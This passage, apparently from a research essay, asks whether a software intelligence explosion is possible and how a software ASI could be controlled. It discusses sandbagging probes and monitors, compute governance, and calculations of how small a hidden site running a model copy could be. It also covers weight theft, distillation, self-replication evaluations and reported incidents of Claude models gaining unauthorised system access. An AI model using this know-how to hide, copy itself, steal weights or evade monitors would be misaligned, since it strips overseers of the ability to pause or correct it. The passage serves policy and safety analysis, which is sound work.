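The lowest figures come from a team led by Hans Gundlach, which retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Most of the improvement came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. This counts against an intelligence explosion on fixed chips, because an idea that helps only in a bigger training run is of little use to a company without the chips for one. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found such ideas because they were planning bigger runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look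 for other kinds of improvement.

A different estimate of software efficiency growth can reverse the conclusion. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would fall from about 15 percent per point to 7 percent, below the 9 percent they observed. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, the threshold would rise to 18 percent.

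### Davidson's case for an explosion

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls the shortage of chips the best objection to an explosion and responds to Epoch AI's version of it. Epoch AI cited an estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. It argued that if σ were the same for AI research, an explosion would end before software became even ten times more efficient.

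Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The manufacturing data typically cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, but an explosion would increase AI labour by many factors of ten. The data also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

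He also argues that companies find ways around a shortage if they have time to reorganise. A factory might need years to make good use of many new workers, while fast-thinking AIs might redesign a research programme in days or weeks. They could plan experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early, and learn more from small ones.

If better software makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and the number of those stays fixed. Davidson replies that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet software kept improving.

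His last argument is based on the maximum speed-up that each value of σ allows. He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. This would rule out most economic estimates of σ, but it depends on his judgement of what such researchers could do.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.833 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion, in which better software makes training at least 100,000 times more effective within a year, without new hardware. If software improved threefold each year, the same gain would take more than ten years. Simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggest a less dramatic speed-up. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times faster than today and might be more than ten times faster, but it would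 not be 30 times faster without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

### The case against

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) reach a more pessimistic result even without assuming a ceiling. They set σ at 1 and give computing two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. They estimate that efficiency tripled each year while computing for research grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. Efficiency therefore grew almost as fast as research inputs overall, a return of about 0.96. But if the stock of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, and its one-third weight cuts the return to about 0.3, far too low for an explosion.

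Inference Magazine accepts that AI will eventually do AI research, and that it may soon be better than any human at judging which experiments will work. It expects the shortage of computing power to keep the effect small until then. It also questions the common assumption that a company would run millions of AI researchers on the chips it used for training, since the company would need those chips to train the next model.

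The article's rough guess is that companies use 60 percent of their computing for customers, 30 percent for training the next model and 10 percent for experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. So companies may have more room than the article supposes to make better use of their experimental computing. A company could also take chips away from paying customers, but it would lose revenue that pays for new chips.

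Training also takes time. Eth and Davidson call this a major obstacle, since each new generation of AI could take months to train no matter how quickly its designers think. Better software could shorten training, but only if the company used it to train a similar model faster instead of a more capable one in the same time.

### What an experiment could settle

Tadepalli considers the growth rate of efficiency the most important thing to measure. In his simulations, knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for all other inputs combined. AI companies could help by publishing how much computing they use to train their models, which has become hard to estimate for models since 2024.

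But his model has no experiments in it, and the dispute between Davidson and the sceptics is mostly about experiments. To settle it, someone would have to measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare how much progress they make. This would be expensive, though less so if a company varied AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper but less reliable option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

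Suppose a company gave some teams ten times as much research labour on the same chips. With equal weights on labour and chips, their output would rise 1.8-fold if σ were 0.5, 3.2-fold if it were 1, and 4.3-fold if it were 2. Researchers could distinguish these values with a large trial, but they would struggle to distinguish a σ of 1 from 0.833, the bottom of Davidson's range, at which output would rise 2.8-fold. Yet with a million times the labour, research could go 1,000 times faster if σ were 1 and only 24 times faster if it were 0.833.

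## Whether being software makes it easier or harder to control

The faster AI improved itself, the more its developers would need ways to stop it, examine it and undo their mistakes. If an ASI were software, its owner could pause it, study every number inside it and restore an earlier version. But anyone else who obtained the file could run the same ASI on machines the owner couldn't reach.

### Saving and restoring a model

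A model's weights don't change while it is in use, so an operator can pause a copy mid-task by saving only its key-value cache and the files it was working on. In Dean's example, the cache is about 25 gigabytes. The operator could reload both a year later, and the copy would continue from the next token.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend that developers store the full state of the most advanced AIs whenever they shut one down. If this costs too much, developers could keep whatever someone would need to reconstruct that state exactly, such as the trained model and everything its users typed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending about 0.1 percent of an AI's budget on this. They are mainly concerned with the welfare of the AIs, which people might one day want to revive, but they add that the records could be useful for safety. After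 an accident, investigators could rerun the model from an hour beforehand and look for the point where it went wrong. (The chips would have to round numbers the same way each time, or the rerun might drift away from the original.)

An operator can pause an ASI on weak evidence because a pause is reversible. A company that suspected its ASI of lying could stop every copy on its own machines, investigate for a week, and restart them if it found nothing. The company would lose a week's revenue, but the ASI would be unchanged.

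Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that an earlier saved version of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it. If retraining had made an ASI slightly less honest, the older version might detect the change even if people had missed it. This wouldn't work if the older version had the same flaw, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Restoring a backup resets only the model. If the ASI has already moved money, persuaded someone to do something or sent its weights to another machine, going back to last week's version doesn't undo any of that.

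### Testing it and looking inside

Testers can start a model from the same saved state every time and change a single word. An employer can't test a new employee's response to a thousand different bribes this way, because the employee would remember the first offer. Researchers usually gave each model the same task ten times for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing up to late 2025.

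Repeated tests find common faults more easily than rare ones. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, testers have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it in a thousand runs and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. A popular chatbot can receive more than a billion messages a day, so a fault that occurred in one message per billion would turn up at least once a day on average. Testers would need about 3 billion runs to be fairly sure of seeing that fault before users did.

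Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. It found no model reasoning about doing this, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The institute acknowledges that its search could have missed sandbagging that a model didn't write about.

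Researchers can also look inside the model. A neuroscientist can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a living human brain, whereas a model's operator can read every number in the calculation. The institute used this access to train "probes", small programs that look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's written output did worse as the tasks got harder. But both methods became less accurate when a larger model worked on a more complicated task. Researchers can read all the numbers without knowing what they mean, and an ASI would presumably be harder to understand than the models in these experiments.

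Exact copies would also help an attacker. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on one copy of a digital mind until they found a psychological weakness, then use it against all the others. The owner would have a similar advantage when repairing faults, because one corrected set of weights could replace the old one on every machine the owner controls.

### Counting chips and switching them off

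Even if nobody could keep track of the software, governments could try to keep track of the chips. This approach, called compute governance, relies on the fact that AI chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, and that large data centres are conspicuous and use a lot of electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

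- preventing forbidden work on the chips that inspectors already monitor
- making sure that new chips go to monitored sites
- finding chips that someone has hidden

They think the first task is technically manageable. Inspectors could combine cameras with measurements of power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to a whole site from one point.

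The second task is feasible because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether this is technically possible. Persuading the United States and China to agree to it and trust each other's inspections could be much harder.

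In 2026 these proposals had mostly not been put into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April of that year, describes international plans as conceptual or in early negotiation. It adds that the plans rely on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a company trained only what it declared.

Export controls are the main form of compute governance in use, and seem partly effective. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked comments from July 2026 by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liang said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a leading model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

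But the controls didn't stop Moonshot from producing Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, believed that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or located in Thailand and accessed over the internet. The same month, two members of Congress addressed a different problem by proposing the Frontier Act, which would let the US government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though the government could enforce a suspension only on machines it could find.

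### Could a large model hide?

An ASI might seem too big to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten's third task, finding hidden chips, gives a way to check. They describe what an observer could see from outside sites of different sizes:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building that size |
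| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, and the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized commercial building, of which there are millions.

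Dean's imagined model has 10 trillion weights and takes up 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 63 of them could hold the model, and they would easily fit in the container. The next table gives the same calculation for models of other sizes, assuming about a kilowatt per chip.

| Weights in the model | Size at four bits | H100s needed to hold it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 trillion | 800 terabytes | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
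| 200 trillion | 100 terabytes | 1,250 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10 trillion | 5 terabytes | 63 | 63 kilowatts |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 18 kilowatts |
| 2 trillion | 1 terabyte | 13 | 13 kilowatts |

A model would need about 1,600 trillion weights, 160 times as many as Dean's, before the weights alone required a site that satellites can reliably find. So the claim that a large model couldn't hide is wrong if it refers to a single copy.

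The 63 chips would have only about 40 gigabytes of memory left, enough for one copy at Dean's figure of 25 gigabytes each. That copy would be fairly slow. If it had to read all its weights for every token, Erdil's formula would limit it to about 28 tokens a second, roughly three times the speed of human thought. One such copy of an ASI might still be dangerous, for example by being much better than people at hacking or persuasion, but it couldn't do the work of a million researchers.

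Secretly training an ASI, or secretly running hundreds of thousands of fast copies of one, would be much harder than hiding one copy of a finished model, because both would take a large site. A developer who trained a model on 30,000 chips, for example, would need about 30 megawatts.

Hidden sites could be larger than the table suggests if someone disguised them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, and they guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. A million H100s could hold nearly 16,000 sets of Dean's weights, though most of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to ordinary owners who don't publish what they have. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one public study,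 so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A copy could run on 63 rented chips in an ordinary data centre, where it would look like any other customer, so it may not need a secret building. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing, and the monitoring meant for that doesn't fully exist yet.

### When smaller models catch up

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Running Dean's model on 63 H100s would exceed that limit, so doing it in secret would break the rules. But Dean assumed that better software would shrink the model to 2 trillion weights within a year. It would then fit on 13 H100s, which its owner wouldn't have to declare.

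The treaty could lower its limit, but inspectors would then have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as models need less computing power. Their analysis also leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, which could run a small enough model.

Open-weight models show how quickly an ability can spread. The UK AI Security Institute put them four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025, after the gap had narrowed for two years. They were still slightly behind in 2026. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 trailed the top American models overall but claimed it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In early November its successor, Kimi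 K3.1 Pro, was 14 points behind the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index.

If the lag stayed at four to eight months, a government that tightly controlled the first ASI would have less than a year before anyone could download something similar. But the lag might change. A software intelligence explosion would let the leader get much further ahead in those months, and a shortage of chips could hold back the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models. Governments could also ban such releases. The institute expects even a short delay to give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

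### Theft of the weights

Most of an owner's advantages depend on nobody else having the file. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software around a model, and the most capable states more than 80 percent.

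RAND also defined five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the last. It recommended urgent measures such as keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. Companies could have taken all of these measures within a year, but at the time few had.

At the end of 2026 the leading companies still seemed unable to keep out a determined state's hackers. In December the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not confirm the report, but it is consistent with a risk report Anthropic released in August. In it, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against advanced government-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer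 had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

Level 3 is a defence against organised criminals and disloyal employees. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 measures for reaching it and describes them as feasible within six to twelve months. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still in its first revision, defines the much more demanding Level 5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

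Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating their systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. These steps could slow research, so a company in a close race has a reason to put them off.

RAND's levels also describe human attackers. An ASI that tried to steal its own weights would already be running on the company's machines, and it might be a better hacker than any of the people the defences were designed to stop.

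Protecting the file wouldn't stop a rival from building something similar. In another report, RAND points out that a company can keep weights in one secure place, but its knowledge of how to train a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. A rival who learned the methods wouldn't need the weights, though they would still need the chips and months of training.

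### Weights that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of them. If it later finds a dangerous fault, it can correct the version on its website, but it can't change or delete the copies people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute reports that users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off any separate program that monitors the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

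Developers may be able to prevent a model from learning some dangerous skills. The institute mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can do this while preserving useful skills. It is unclear how precisely developers can do this, and an ASI might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face provided an example that month when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

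This argument is good when applied to models whose misuse causes repairable damage. It is weaker for an ASI, because having mostly defenders among the other users wouldn't help much if even one user could cause an irreversible disaster.

### Copying the ability without the file

Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability using only its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses several Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on a large scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million over the same period to Moonshot. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

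If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, or only about 1 percent of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A student model needs far less text from its teacher than from the internet because it has already learned language and general knowledge before distillation starts.

A model trained on another model's outputs, a process called distillation, doesn't inherit that model's safeguards. Anthropic found in its research that distillation could contribute to dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. So even if a company keeps its weights secure, others could use its model's outputs to create a version without those safeguards.

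Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. Transformer notes that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

Owners can make distillation harder. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results and turned to models with weaker protection. The surest defence against outsiders would be to deny them all access to the ASI. A government might accept this, but a company would lose most of the income it had built the ASI to earn.

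### Could a model copy itself?

To escape by itself, a model would need to obtain its own weights, find money and chips, start running on the new machines, and keep running without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on simplified versions of these steps since 2023.

On 11 of the institute's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at early steps, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider, and worse at setting themselves up on the new machines and staying there.

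These controlled tests measured separate skills, often with simulated versions of outside services such as payment systems. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that fails them probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail in practice. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to do everything in sequence while avoiding detection. It also reported no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

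If an escape took five steps and a model had a 60 percent chance of completing each one, it would complete all five only about 8 percent of the time. But if 30 copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 91 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because copies often fail in the same way and a failed attempt might alert the people in charge. Still, a single copy's low success rate is less reassuring when an operator runs millions of copies.

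The tests cover models released up to October 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable. In 2026, models also went beyond the limits of a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone set up an outside test environment incorrectly. Gaining this access is different from self-copying, but the incidents show that containment can fail because of an ordinary mistake.

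### Stopping every copy in time

An operator can stop all the copies on its own machines at once. Stopping those on other people's machines is much harder, because each one that remains can keep working and may be able to start more. If an ASI were running at 100 sites, and the authorities had an independent 99 percent chance of shutting down each one, their chance of shutting down all 100 would be about 37 percent. Even if they succeeded, anyone with the file could start the ASI again on new chips.

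Bostrom and Shulman warn that a group of digital minds with a common goal could spread across several countries, so that no single government could stop it. Threatening individual members with punishment might also fail if each was willing to sacrifice itself for the group.

An ASI's speed would leave its overseers less time to respond. If they took an hour to notice a problem and agree on what to do, an ASI thinking at ten times human speed would do ten hours' worth of human thinking in that hour. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do nearly 14 months' worth.

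Overseers would benefit from Amdahl's law, because much of what an ASI might want to do takes time in the outside world. It would still have to wait for files to transfer, people to reply to messages and someone to deliver equipment. An attack entirely inside computer networks would involve much less waiting.

The operator could also run the ASI more slowly, or make it pause for approval before important actions. Automatic monitors could watch the ASI as fast as it ran, although a monitor based on the same model might share its mistakes. These measures would work only on machines the operator controlled, and a company would be reluctant to slow its ASI down if a competitor's ran at full speed.

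### If the hardware could not be copied

An ASI on mortal hardware would be easier to contain. A thief would have to steal the machine itself, and the ASI couldn't spread through the internet. Inspectors who destroyed the machine would know there was no duplicate elsewhere. Distillation would still be possible, because it requires only the machine's answers, but the owners could limit who received those.

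The same ASI would be harder to correct. Its owners couldn't try a risky change on a duplicate first, or undo it if it made the machine worse. If the machine kept learning, each test would alter it slightly, so no two tests would start from the same point. If a company trained a thousand such machines, each would have learned separately. Finding that one was trustworthy would be only weak evidence about the others, and the company would have to correct faults one machine at a time.

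Even pausing a superintelligence made of living neurons would be difficult. The cells in Cortical Labs' computer need constant care, and nobody can store what they have learned. Shutting down a superintelligent version would destroy it permanently. Its owners would probably want much stronger evidence of danger before doing that than before pausing a program, and by then it might be too late.

Engineers could examine an analog chip more closely by measuring its components. But measurements accurate enough to reveal everything the chip had learned would also let someone simulate it on a digital computer. The inspection would then create a file that someone could steal.

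Being hard to copy also would not affect what an ASI tried to do. A single machine with bad goals could still persuade or deceive its users, although Bennett expects AGI to be "safer, but more limited" than theorists suppose.

A chip like Taalas's would combine some advantages of both kinds of hardware. All chips with the same design contain the same weights, so testers could run thousands of identical trials. Inspectors could also count the chips. The owner could make small corrections in the chip's rewritable memory, but fixing a serious fault would require manufacturing new chips.

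The chip would not protect the weights during training, however, because the developer would first have to train the model on ordinary computers. At that stage the ASI would exist as a file, and a thief who copied it could run it without the special chips.
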